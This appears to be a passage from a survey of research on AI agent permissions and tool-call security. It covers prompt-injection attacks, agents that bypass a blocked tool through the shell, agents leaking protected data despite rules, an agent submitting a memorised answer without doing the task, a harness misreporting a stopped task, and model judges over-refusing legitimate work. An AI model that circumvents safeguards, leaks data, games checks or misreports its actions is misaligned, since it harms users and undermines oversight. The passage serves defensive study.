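In the runs without guidance, where models had not been told which tools were forbidden, they chose forbidden tools in 48–68% of cases. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives this range as the rate for models instructed not to use those tools. With the written list, the rate fell to between 4% and 37%, and no model reached zero. Uppala found no reliable link between a model's general ability and its compliance.

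An agent free to decline would probably do better. Uppala also ran 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy and let the models answer without calling a tool. With the written list, Haiku made no call in 99% of them. These requests differ from the 200 tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that having to call a tool explains much of Haiku's 11.5%. All three models are also small, and the newest dates from 2025, so current models may comply more often. A developer who relies on instructions would still have to measure the rate for every new model.

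The proxy enforces the agent's permissions whether or not the model complies. It checks the agent's role when the harness requests the list of tools and again when the harness makes a call, so a call to a hidden tool fails even if the model invents the name or copies it from planted text. The proxy typically took about 1.5 milliseconds to produce the list. Uppala assumes that the agent's credential is genuine and that nobody has tampered with the tool registry. The design doesn't cover an agent that delegates work to another agent with broader permissions.

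The 0% failure rate follows from how the test counts failures. A task fails only if the model calls a tool that isn't permitted. When the model can call only permitted tools, no task can fail, and a model that picked tools at random would also score 0%. The test doesn't measure what a call does, so a payments agent that refunds the wrong customer gets the same score as one that refunds the right customer.

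When models could decline and had the filtered list, Llama still called a tool for 71% of the requests that no permitted tool could satisfy, compared with 14% for Qwen and 1% for Haiku. Some of those calls may have been harmless searches and others mistaken changes to someone's records, but none would count as a violation. On 140 requests that the agent was allowed to fulfil, replacing the written list with the filter raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% to 82.1% but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%, even though the proxy refused no permitted calls.

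### Where three coding agents check access

Uppala's proxy handled every tool in the test, whereas coding agents use separate checks for different tools. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined where those checks apply in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI.

The researchers took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in coding agents. They judged 11 to be essentially the same, 14 to work differently, and 65 to be missing. The other 26 existed but relied on the model obeying instructions or on a check that the agent could bypass by another route.

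The count of 65 missing mechanisms is a poor measure of risk. Li and colleagues based 84 of the 116 verdicts on documentation and argument alone. They also counted a missing debugger the same as a missing privilege boundary. They looked for protections inside the agent, so sandboxing the whole agent, even in a virtual machine with no network, would change none of the verdicts.

Their thirteen experiments are more informative about specific controls. Each run used a fresh container with no internet access. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued the tool calls, which shows what the harness blocks regardless of the model's behavior. In others, GPT-6.1 Sol chose the tool calls, usually in five runs per set-up. Li and colleagues judged the results by inspecting the container, because a tool's own report can be wrong. In one case, a tool printed "deleted" for a command that the harness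 had refused.

**Files.** Whether an agent could write outside its workspace depended largely on the permission mode. In default mode, Codex's kernel sandbox and Claude Code's approval prompt both prevented it. No user was present to answer the prompt, so this result doesn't show that a person would refuse the write. In bypass mode, which switches these protections off, only Gemini CLI's file tool still blocked the write, and a shell command could write there in all three products. With the real model, Gemini CLI wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write.

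Li and colleagues conclude that these agents enforce boundaries per tool rather than per process. This is true of Gemini CLI's file check, but Codex's default sandbox limits processes, and that sandbox held in their test. It seems safer to conclude only that a check in one tool is not a boundary if another tool can cause the same effect.

Claude Code and Gemini CLI check the destination of requests made with their built-in web tools, but a scripted shell command reached an internal server under both products and under Codex. With the real model, Codex's agent reached the server in all five runs, Gemini CLI's agent reached it in one, and Claude Code's agent never tried. OpenAI documents that Codex blocks network access for commands by default, so the Codex result presumably comes from a mode without that limit.

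**Sub-agents.** All three products let an agent delegate part of its task to a sub-agent. In all 45 runs (five for each product in each of three permission modes), the sub-agent could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could, so delegating gave an agent no extra file access. However, none of the products automatically reduced a sub-agent's access to fit its task. Under least privilege, a sub-agent that only summarises an issue would have less access than the agent that edits the code.

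**Environment variables.** Under every harness, a process could read the environment variables of another process that belonged to the same user. Removing a cloud key from the test run's environment therefore doesn't protect the key if a harness running under the same account still has it in its own environment. Bubblewrap's private process namespace should protect the key, as should cleaning the environment before the harness starts.

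When the researchers asked the model to read such a secret, it printed the secret in five of five runs under Codex and four of five under Claude Code. Under Gemini CLI it masked the secret every time, although nothing in Gemini CLI enforced the masking. All three products used the same model, so the difference probably comes from the instructions and tools each harness supplies.

In bypass mode, all three agents could edit their own settings files, although Li and colleagues didn't test whether the products then applied the changes. Claude Code also reported that it had stopped a background task whose process was still running, so a user could wrongly believe that the task's effects had ended. The model-based approvers in Claude Code and Codex both blocked the action in all ten tests in which the approver's reply was missing or unusable. The researchers didn't try to make either approver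 accept a harmful action.

Five runs per set-up are too few to estimate rates precisely. If something happens in all five, the 95% interval for its true rate still extends down to 5 ÷ (5 + 1.96²) ≈ 0.57, so it might fail to happen in about four runs out of ten. The scripted runs don't have this problem because the harness responds the same way each time. Results from both kinds of run apply to the product versions tested, and they show whether a boundary held, not how often an attacker could get an agent to cross it.

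### Attacks on four personal assistants

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on four open-source assistants: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. These run on a user's computer, answer messages and can install add-ons called skills. The attacker could send messages to the agent or supply a malicious skill. Each test began from the same saved virtual machine. A monitor in the kernel recorded whether the forbidden effect occurred, so the result didn't depend on what the agent reported. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

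The table gives the number of successful attacks out of those that applied to each product:

| What the attacks tried to breach | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over which commands and code run | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users and between skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Protection of the computer, its secrets and the agent's own files | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
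| Limits on outgoing messages and requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protection of logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |

Sandboxing made the clearest difference to the five attacks on the computer and its secrets. All five succeeded against OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default. Nanobot, run with its optional sandbox on, blocked all five. IronClaw and NemoClaw each failed to block one, which Pirch and colleagues attribute to minor mistakes. The products differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the results fit the theory that a limit enforced outside the model holds wherever it is complete.

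A sandbox did much less to separate users of the same agent. In all four products, an attacker could obtain a secret that another user had given the agent, because the sandbox enclosed the whole agent, including both users' information.

All four agents also sent an unsolicited message to someone outside the conversation at the attacker's request. NemoClaw blocked arbitrary web requests but still sent the message, presumably because it went through the messaging service that the agent needs for its work. A monitor with a simple rule could have helped here by checking the recipient against a list of approved contacts, but none of the four agents had this protection.

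Pirch and colleagues repeated the tests on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three other models. IronClaw's results stayed the same except in one test, where GPT-5.5 returned only a redacted version of another user's secret. In OpenClaw, 16 attacks succeeded with the original model, Qwen3.5, and 5 succeeded with GPT-5.5.

The researchers conclude that the choice of model makes little difference to the success of a substantial part of the attacks, but the OpenClaw results suggest that it matters a lot where no mechanism enforces the limit. All five attacks on the computer and its secrets failed against OpenClaw with GPT-5.5, even though OpenClaw had no sandbox. The researchers did little to adapt those attacks to the new model, so a differently worded request might have worked. IronClaw's results are better evidence of protection because it blocked four of the same five attacks with every model.

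One success in three attempts was enough, so the results show what can happen in these products but not how often. The researchers used the recommended default settings where possible, but an administrator could configure some of the products more strictly.

### What restrictions cost

The checks take very little time. Sandlock, for example, adds 5 milliseconds to a command. An agent loses far more when a restriction blocks the usual way of doing a task. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Permission Denied* using Boundary-Bench, which adds security restrictions to Terminal-Bench, an existing set of 89 command-line tasks. They work at Accomplish AI, which funded the study.

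Boundary-Bench has three policy levels. At the open level, the agent runs as administrator with a writable disk and free network access. At the middle level, it runs as an ordinary user. The strictest level also makes most of the disk read-only, closes the remaining routes to extra privileges, and limits the network to 205 domains that developers commonly use. The researchers tested twelve pairs of model and harness on 89 tasks, running each task three times at each level, for a total of 9,612 trials. They did not tell the agents about the restrictions, which appeared only as ordinary error messages.

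Under the strictest policy, success fell for all twelve pairs, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Some pairs lost more in success and others more in money:

| Model and harness | Success, open | Success, strictest | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9% | 74.2% | +29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9% | 53.9% | +16.0% |
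| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4% | 55.1% | +21.4% |
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0% | 74.9% | +167.3% |

These figures depend on the agent harness as well as the model. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate at the open level was only 34.5% when it ran in Grok Build instead of Codex.

Part of the loss was unavoidable because the strictest policy rules out seven tasks. Six require writing to a protected system folder, and one requires data from a host that isn't on the list. The other 82 tasks can be solved under the policy. The benchmark's own solutions still passed for 50 of them, and the researchers wrote new ones that passed for the other 32. On these 82 tasks, the drop in success was smaller, between 2.4 and 13.5 points.

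Most of the loss also came from removing administrator rights. Averaged over the twelve pairs and all 89 tasks, the success rate was about 74% at the open level, 61% at the middle level and 59% at the strictest. File and network limits might lower success more if applied alone, because they overlap with the limits on an ordinary user, who already can't write to most system folders. But many developers already run their agents under an ordinary account, and for them the small drop from the middle level to the strictest may be a better guide to how much a sandbox would reduce success.

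### How agents respond to a refusal

On the 82 solvable tasks, agents rarely gave up when the policy blocked something:

| Outcome | Open | Strictest |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

Successful runs also used 14% more tool calls and 26% more tokens, the units of text by which providers charge, under the strictest policy. To find out why costs rose, Davidovich and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex to run each of two tasks 100 times at the open level and 100 times at the strictest. The median cost roughly tripled for both tasks. The success rate stayed at 84% on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. The researchers read the 200 restricted runs and traced nearly all of the extra cost to workarounds, in which the agent abandoned the blocked step and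 either built the software it needed from source or found substitute data elsewhere.

Agents also tried some blocked actions repeatedly. About a third of the 2,051 trials that ran under the strictest policy and had complete records included at least one refusal. Trials that ran into the network limit had 10.5 network refusals on average, and an estimated 62% of these came from repeat attempts to reach a destination the policy had already blocked. Some of these repeats came from package installers, which retry automatically. Agents did not repeat writes that the read-only disk had refused, perhaps because that error looks final.

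The successful workarounds in this benchmark were legitimate because the policy allowed every step. But Gemini CLI's model did much the same thing when it used the shell after its file tool refused a write. An agent can't tell from a bare error message whether someone deliberately forbade the action or something broke, so developers should expect it to look for another route. A message explaining the policy might make the agent stop sooner, but Boundary-Bench didn't test this.

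A refusal can also lead an agent to submit an answer without doing the task. One of the seven ruled-out tasks asks for the number of tokens in a dataset that the agent could not download. In 13 trials the agent submitted the exact number anyway and received credit, because the benchmark checked only the number. Davidovich and colleagues suspect that the models had memorized the answer but can't confirm it.

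A team can predict much of a policy's effect before it deploys an agent. On the 50 tasks whose original solution still worked under the strictest policy, the success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%, and costs rose by 14% on average. On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and costs rose to 2.59 times their former level. A team could therefore run its existing build and test scripts under a planned policy, since an agent is likely to struggle where those scripts fail.

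The results come from one benchmark and one policy, and the researchers state that they measured how much the restrictions hinder the agent, "not their effectiveness as security". Even the strictest level restricts writing but not reading, and the 205 domains it allows include GitHub and Amazon's cloud, where a process with a suitable login could upload data. The profile for the issue comment allows a single domain and blocks most reading, but it would probably hinder the agent more on any task that requires downloading software.

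### How these tests would score the issue comment

Suppose all four studies had tested the agent that fixed the bug and named the customer. Uppala would have counted no violation, because the comment tool was on the permitted list. Li and colleagues would have found no write outside the workspace and no connection to a forbidden host in their file and network tests. Pirch and colleagues would not have flagged the comment, because they check for messages to someone the agent had no reason to contact, and the comment went to the page that the developer had named. Davidovich and colleagues would have recorded a success, because the failing test passed after the fix.

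A comment that left out the customer's name would get the same scores. Given these results, the share of permitted messages that an agent should not have sent could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. To estimate that share, an experiment would need tasks in which the agent is allowed to use every tool it needs, and someone who knows which facts each recipient may receive would have to read what the agent sends.

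## Experiments on permitted calls with the wrong content

Several recent experiments provide some of the data needed for such an estimate. The researchers specified in advance which values a call may contain, or which calls a request requires. They then counted the calls that ordinary tool permissions would allow but that did not match the specification.

### Four ways a permitted call can be wrong

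Suppose the agent's comment tool accepts any issue number on the tracker and can also close issues. Every rule could hold and the agent could still make any of these mistakes:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong recipient or target | The comment goes on issue 754 instead of 745 |
| Information that should not be passed on | The comment names the customer whose data caused the crash |
| An action beyond the request | The agent also closes the issue |
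| A false, hostile or unwelcome message | The comment announces a fix that users can't get yet, or mocks the person who reported the bug |

These errors need different checks. A developer can state the right issue number in three characters. Whether the agent may name the customer depends on a promise that isn't in the call. Closing the issue might be presumptuous or exactly what the developer meant. To judge whether a message is false or hostile, a checker needs to know the facts and who will read it.

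### The issue comment under contextual integrity

Contextual integrity, the privacy theory of the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, treats each disclosure as a flow of information and asks whether the flow fits the norms of its setting. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, list the five parameters that define a flow. For the issue comment they are:

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
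| Sender | The agent, posting for the company with the developer's login |
| Recipient | Anyone who opens the public issue page |
| Subject | The customer |
| Type of information | The business relationship, and the fact that this customer's data caused a crash |
| Transmission principle (the condition for sharing) | The company promised to keep the relationship confidential |

Changing any one row can make the flow appropriate. The company's own engineers could read the name on a private tracker. The public could read that "a customer's data" caused the crash. The public could also read the name if the customer had agreed to publicity or announced the crash itself. If the data had come from the company's demonstration account, no customer would need protection.

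The norm therefore applies to the flow, not the name itself. The same name had already passed from the customer to the company and from the test file to the agent, and both flows were fine.

Software can fill in some of these rows from the tool call, but not the transmission principle, which the call doesn't contain. The login identifies the sender, and the issue number identifies the recipients if the software knows that the page is public. The text identifies the subject and the type of information if the software recognises the name.

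Contextual integrity covers only some of the listed errors. It doesn't cover closing an issue, which isn't a flow of information about anyone, or a false statement that reaches the right people. It covers some timing errors, because an embargo is a condition for sharing information.

Researchers have used the theory to test language models for some years. Dong and colleagues cite ConfAIde and PrivacyLens, two benchmarks from 2024, as evidence that models apply such norms inconsistently. Their own experiment focuses on the step where a model copies something it has read into the arguments of a tool call.

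### Protected information in tool arguments

Each session gave a model the age, gender, income bracket and occupation of an invented person and asked it to prepare a neutral product offer. The model had to answer with a tool call whose fields could hold those four values, although the test's policy barred all four from this call. A memo, standing for text that an attacker could influence, claimed that the fields were required. The researchers tested five strengths of this memo and a sixth condition without it. They also tested four levels of clarity in how they told the model about the policy. They ran every combination once on each of five models, for a total of 120 sessions.

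A session counted as a leak if the arguments contained an exact copy of at least one protected value:

| What the prompt told the model | Sessions with a leak, of 30 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the policy | 20 | 66.7% |
| Use as little data as possible | 18 | 60.0% |
| Don't send these four fields | 14 | 46.7% |
| Don't send them for this purpose and destination, whatever a memo claims | 8 | 26.7% |

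In the 90 sessions with a visible rule, the model broke it 40 times (44.4%). Leaks in the other sessions don't show disobedience, because the model had no instruction to disobey. Across both groups, the 60 leaking sessions contained 195 protected values, an average of 3.25 of the four.

Under the strictest wording, two DeepSeek models leaked in none of 12 sessions and three Claude models leaked in 8 of 18. These samples are too small to rank the models. With no leaks in 12 sessions, the 95% interval for the true rate extends to 3.84 ÷ (12 + 3.84) ≈ 24%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest overall rate, with 5 leaks in 24 sessions, but the software could read arguments from only 14 of its responses and could not detect leaks in the others. Among those 14, the rate is 36%.

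The models' prose did not reliably show what they put in the calls. The DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions and never wrote that they were making an exception, so a monitor looking for such admissions would have missed all 26.

Dong and colleagues also tested whether a secret could influence a call without being copied into it. In theory, information flows if changing only the secret changes the output, so they gave two models incomes of $75,000, $175,000 and $275,000 and kept everything else the same. The calls differed in 58 of the 60 pairs with different incomes, but also in all 120 pairs with the same income, because a model words its answers differently each time. The product tier, the field most likely to reveal the income, was "standard" in all 60 calls. When the policy allowed income to determine the tier, both models followed the permitted rule in every call, so the test could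 have detected an effect. The result is reassuring only for that field and those two models. Applying this definition of information flow to a language model requires repeated runs to separate the secret's influence from ordinary variation.

The study used one invented task, placed the policy, profile and memo in a single prompt, and captured the calls without sending them, so the 44.4% is not an estimate of how often deployed agents leak. The bug-fixing agent had no memo urging it to name the customer and no rule against doing so.

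### Calls that nobody asked for

An agent can exceed a request without outside pressure. A banking agent asked for a balance might also fetch the transaction history and card details. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency with 48 tools that access private data in eight fields, including banking and healthcare. Annotators chose the smallest sufficient set of tools for each of 240 requests. The researchers then wrote precise, moderately precise and vague versions of each request, making 720 in total.

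The average ratio of tools called to tools needed ranged from 1.18 to 2.39 across the seven models, with about 0.7 unneeded calls per request. The wording of the request had the largest effect. The ratio was close to 1 for precise requests and about 2.7 for vague ones, although the same tools would have sufficed for both. DeepSeek-v3 had the lowest ratio, but partly because it missed more of the tools it needed than any other model.

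Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern with a small decision model. Let θ be the agent's estimate of the probability that the request needs a certain tool. An unneeded call costs c⁺ and a missed call costs c⁻. Making the call has an expected cost of (1 − θ)c⁺, and omitting it has an expected cost of θc⁻, so the agent should make the call when

θ > c⁺ ÷ (c⁺ + c⁻).

If a missed call counts nine times as much as an unneeded one, the threshold for calling a tool is a 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10% chance that it is needed. When a request is vague, many tools exceed that threshold. The researchers offer this as an interpretation and don't claim that models compute it, but it fits their finding that making the models' output more or less random did not significantly change the ratio.

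People who reviewed 340 unneeded calls judged 71.2% unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% wanted. The unwanted share was 93.3% for precise requests and 63.9% for vague ones. Limiting an agent to the literal wording of a request is therefore reasonable when the request is precise, but too strict for some users who make vague requests.

The benchmark measures which tools an agent calls, but not what the agent later does with the data. Whatever an agent reads stays in its prompt and can end up in the arguments of a later call, so avoiding an unneeded read removes that risk.

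One remedy the researchers tried, SelfAudit, makes the model justify each planned call from the user's words and then delete the calls it can't justify. On moderate and vague requests, this lowered the ratio from 2.28 to 1.68, while the share of needed tools that the model called fell from 94% to 89%. Most of the reduction came from deleting calls, since the ratio rose to 2.42 when models wrote justifications without deleting anything.

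An exact list of permitted tools worked better, with a ratio of 0.96 and 95% of the needed tools called. But when the researchers added unneeded tools to the list, the models used them roughly in proportion to how many there were. The list therefore has to be exact, and in this test the people who wrote it already knew which tools were needed.

### Cutting authority down to the request

ToolFilter, an existing defence, tries to work out from the request which tools the task needs, and gives the agent only those. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) reports that, with the model Qwen3-max, ToolFilter reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 21.2% to 1.5%. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 66.3% to 48.3%, presumably because it sometimes removed a tool that the agent needed. ToolFilter was noticeably weaker against attacks that kept the intended tool and changed an argument,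 such as the payee of a bank transfer.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, narrow the arguments as well as the tools. Their gateway stands between the agent and an application:

1. The gateway takes the user's authenticated message. Attachments, web pages and tool results cannot add authority.
2. A set of rules or a model turns the message into a short-lived certificate, which lists the permitted kinds of action, the resources and the size of the effects.
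3. The gateway hides every tool that falls outside the certificate or outside the login's standing permissions.
4. When the agent proposes a call, the gateway compares its contents with the certificate. It refuses a mismatch or asks the user to clarify, and it can turn a risky call that matches into a draft for review.

A request to create an entry for 23.50 doesn't authorize an entry for 2,350. If the user asks the agent to find duplicate records and delete the one the user approves, the gateway issues one certificate for the search and another for the deletion after the user approves a record.

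In this design, the gateway allows only actions that both the login and the certificate permit. The agent therefore can't exceed the login's permissions, even if the certificate is wrong. But it is certain to stay within what the user requested only if the certificate is accurate.

Zhu and Wang ran 306 trials with real models on synthetic tasks, and no unsafe action was completed. The gateway wrongly accepted some authority, at rates between 9% and 27%, but always as unexecuted drafts. A stricter processing step removed these cases but, according to Zhu and Wang, substantially reduced utility. They consider the certificate's precision the main remaining problem.

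The certificate would permit one comment on issue 745 but would place no useful limit on its wording. However, the gateway might hold the comment as a draft for the developer to read.

### Checking where a value came from

Provenance tracking records the source of each text an agent reads and traces the values in a proposed call back to those sources. If an email address in a payment request comes only from a stranger's web page, a monitor can refuse the request even though the address looks normal.

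Provenance tracking fails when the wrong value comes from a trusted source. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2027) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager". The agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. Provenance tracking accepts the address because the directory is trusted, although the user never chose it. Old email threads and outdated directories can cause the same mistake without an attacker.

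Their system, IntentFlow, adds a comparison with the request:

1. A model turns the request into a record of the intended action, recipients, files and other targets. A directory that people maintain by hand translates phrases such as "my manager" into addresses.
2. For each argument in a proposed call, IntentFlow puts the value into a standard form and searches the request and the documents for it. The value receives the label of its source, and a list receives the label of its least trusted item.
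3. An argument that determines whom or what the call reaches must match the record or appear in the request, and its source must be acceptable. Text fields may also take material from documents, because a summary has to.
4. IntentFlow takes a fingerprint of the approved call and checks it again just before the tool runs, so that nothing can change in between.

The researchers tested this on 50 attacks whose wrong values came from trusted material. Provenance tracking alone let all 50 through. IntentFlow blocked them all and allowed all 50 ordinary tasks in the set. A simpler check, which required every value to appear word for word in the request, also blocked all 50 attacks but rejected 16 ordinary tasks, because people write "my manager" rather than an address.

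On a larger set of 200 attacks, 24 got past IntentFlow. Sorting the attacks by the part of the call that they altered shows why:

| What the attack altered | Attacks that passed |
|---|---|
| Recipient, participants, file path, attachment or service address | 0 of 134 |
| Database query | 0 of 34 |
| Date of an event | 0 of 8 |
| Email subject, event description or file contents | 24 of 24 |

The overall rate of 12.0% thus depends on the mix of attacks in the test. It would have been zero if no attacks had targeted free text and 100% if all of them had. Ameur and colleagues state that their system is not meant to prevent harmful text from being sent to an authorized recipient.

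These results show how well the checks work with correct inputs, because the researchers supplied accurate records of intent, source labels and the role of each argument. When nobody had declared the roles of a tool's arguments, the software missed 25.9% of the arguments that determine a target. The test also fed corrupted calls straight to IntentFlow, so the undefended success rate was 100% by design. In a separate trial, a live agent built on GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, made 17 corrupted calls in 110 attacks, and IntentFlow blocked all 17.

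ToolFence uses provenance differently. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a model turns the request into a set of capabilities. Each capability names a tool, a type of effect, a number of uses and a rule for every argument. A rule can require the argument to equal a value from the request or a trusted record, require it to come from a particular field of a particular tool's output, or let the agent choose it. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the payee must come from that file. ToolFence rejects a payment to an account number from a chat message, and it also rejects a second payment.

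A fixed program then checks each call. If the agent needs something that the capabilities don't cover, a separate model reviews the request and can add a capability, after which the program checks the call again. Li and colleagues removed parts of ToolFence to find out what each contributes. These results are for Llama 3.3 70B on Agent Security Bench, a set of tasks with planted instructions and corrupted memories:

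| Configuration | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% |
| Full ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% |
| Without the argument rules | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| Without the option to add capabilities | 4.8% | 35.8% |
| A model judges every call instead | 7.0% | 42.0% |

The argument rules provide most of the security. The option to add capabilities keeps the agent useful, and without it ToolFence completed fewer tasks than an agent with no defence. In a separate test of added capabilities, ToolFence wrongly accepted five proposals. All five came from one task in which the user's own request described the attacker's account as a new landlord's, an error that provenance tracking can't correct because it came from a trusted source.

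Neither ToolFence nor IntentFlow would have stopped the issue comment, because both would fix the issue number but leave the wording to the agent. Dong and colleagues built a monitor that inspects the wording. Its rule has the form allow(s, d, p, r, f), where s is the source, d the piece of data, p the purpose, r the recipient and f the field. For the comment, the source would be the test file, the data would be the customer's name, the purpose would be reporting the status of a bug, the recipient would be the public issue and the field would be the comment's text. If an operator had recorded that this name may not go to the public, the monitor would find the name in the text and block the call.

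In a small test with prepared calls, that monitor blocked all 21 prohibited calls and allowed all three permitted ones. It recognises exact values and conversions that somebody has registered, but not free paraphrase.

### Fixed rules over attributes that a model infers

Records of intent and capabilities have to be written for each request. Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, propose one short policy for all requests. For every proposed call, a model answers five questions by choosing from fixed options:

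| Question | Options |
|---|---|
| Does the user want an action? | Yes, no |
| Is the goal clear? | Clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible |
| Could the action disclose private data or do irreversible harm? | High risk, low risk |
| Does the tool serve the goal? | Directly, as a necessary first step, as an optional aid, not at all |
| Does the request justify the arguments? | Yes, no |

A fixed list of rules then decides, and the first one that applies settles the matter:

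1. Refuse if the user wants no action or the goal is incomprehensible.
2. Refuse if the tool doesn't serve the goal or the request doesn't justify the arguments.
3. Refuse a high-risk call if the goal is ambiguous or the tool is only an optional aid.
4. Allow any remaining low-risk call.
5. Allow a call if the goal is clear and the tool serves it directly or as a necessary first step.
6. Refuse everything else.

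There are only 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 96 possible sets of answers, so a security team could review the decision for each. The model can't add rules or decide whether to allow a call, and an unreadable answer leads to a refusal. The agent also receives the reason for a refusal, which helps it correct the call.

Ma and colleagues tested MetaPermit on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a set of more open-ended tasks. With the model Qwen3-235B, MetaPermit reduced attack success from 26.5% to zero in 7,545 attacks, but it also reduced completion of the users' tasks from 62.4% to 50.1%. Most of the drop in task completion came from AgentDyn. On its GitHub tasks, which resemble the work in the issue example, completion fell from 69.1% to 19.2%.

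In a harder test, the researchers gave MetaPermit 95 malicious calls along with planted text meant to influence the five answers. The text often lowered the risk rating, but MetaPermit refused all 95 calls because other answers still counted against them.

The developer wants an action, the goal is clear, and the comment tool serves it directly, so the outcome for the issue comment depends on whether the model finds that the request justifies the arguments. If it does, rule 5 allows the comment even when the model has rated it high-risk for disclosing private data. Under the model's instructions, a value is unjustified if it appears only in tool results and the request doesn't need it. A model that applied this to the customer's name would stop the comment, but it might also stop a harmless comment that names the faulty function, since that name comes from the same files. The experiments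 don't show how a model would treat single words inside a message.

### What the remedies cost

The main results, with attack success and completed tasks before and after each defence, are:

| Remedy and test | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| ToolFilter, AgentDojo with Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 1.5% | 66.3% → 48.3% |
| ToolFence, AgentDojo with Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
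| ToolFence, AgentLAB with Qwen3-max | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% |
| MetaPermit, AgentDojo and AgentDyn with Qwen3-235B | 26.5% → 0% | 62.4% → 50.1% |
| IntentFlow, 200 synthetic attacks | 100% → 12.0% | 100% → 100% |
| Certificates, 306 trials | No unsafe action completed | "Substantial" loss with the stricter step |

The MetaPermit figures are for tasks completed during an attack, while the others are for tasks with no attack present. AgentLAB spreads an attack over many steps, so each step looks like a normal part of the work. ToolFence's result on it suggests that checking calls one at a time is much less effective against such attacks. IntentFlow's 100% is for the ordinary versions of the attacked tasks. It allowed 46 of 50 harder ones, and only 14 of 30 with service addresses that were hard to resolve. Asking the user about unclear cases raised that 14 to 28, on the optimistic assumption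 that the user always answers correctly.

Comparisons between these papers are risky. CaMeL, a 2025 defence that separates planning from the reading of untrusted data, completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks in its developers' tests, according to Ma and colleagues. In the ToolFence tests, CaMeL completed 43.1% with Qwen3-max. Each team also tested its rivals' systems itself, using a model that may not have suited them.

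### Fixed rules or a model's judgment

Defenders of fixed rules value them because the same input always gives the same decision, and planted instructions can't create exceptions. The drawback is that somebody has to state the right answer in advance, and the evidence for this drawback is fairly consistent. The word-for-word check refused 16 of 50 ordinary tasks, ToolFence without added capabilities did worse than no defence, and most of the GitHub tasks failed under MetaPermit.

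A model that judges each call can read the context and needs no list, but it can make mistakes, and planted text may steer it. In the ToolFence comparison, the judge let through slightly more attacks than the full ToolFence system (7.0% against 5.1%) and completed slightly fewer tasks. Its runtime was 3.6 times that of an undefended agent, against 1.8 times for ToolFence. Ma and colleagues replaced their rules with a direct verdict from the same model. On a sample of cases with Qwen3-235B, the judge allowed only 0.25% of attacks, but the agent completed only 12.75% of its tasks, compared with 29.25% under MetaPermit. In these tests, the judge's larger fault was refusing legitimate work. However, the attacks came from fixed templates, so the results show little about how the judge would handle text tailored to it.

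Fixed rules also give less predictable results when a model supplies their input. Ma and colleagues submitted 50 authorization queries 20 times each. The direct judge gave the same verdict all 20 times for 32% of the queries, and MetaPermit did so for 42%. The five model answers that MetaPermit's rules use to reach a verdict were identical in all 20 runs for only 6% of the queries. The rules sometimes gave the same verdict for different answers, but the verdict still varied for most queries.

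All four systems use a model somewhere, so it is more useful to compare what that model reads. ToolFence's compiler, like the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, doesn't receive tool results. This protects it from text planted there, but it also means the compiler can't determine where the customer's name came from. It seems sensible to use fixed rules for recipients, amounts and file paths, which can be compared with a right answer, and a model's judgment for free text, which usually can't. The experiments provide good support for using rules to check targets, but almost none for using a model to judge free text, because they rarely score it.

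### Tone, truth and timing

For the four kinds of error, the designs reach this far:

| Remedy | Wrong target | Information that should not be passed on | Action beyond the request | False, hostile or unwelcome message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool set cut to the request | No | No | If it needs another tool | No |
| Certificates | Yes, if the certificate is accurate | Only in fields with stated limits | Yes, if the certificate is accurate | No |
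| IntentFlow | Yes | Not in free text | Partly | No |
| ToolFence | Yes | Not in free text | Yes, including repeats, but with looser limits on reading | No |
| MetaPermit | If the model notices | Possibly | If the model notices, except low-risk extras | No |
| Monitor by Dong and colleagues | For recorded data | For recorded data in recognisable form | No | No |

None of these experiments measures whether a message is true, polite or well timed. Dong and colleagues search the arguments for four values. Zhang and colleagues compare sets of tools. Ma and colleagues and the ToolFence tests check what happened in a simulated environment. IntentFlow's eight attacks on dates come closest to testing timing, but they change the date in a calendar entry rather than sending a correct message too early.

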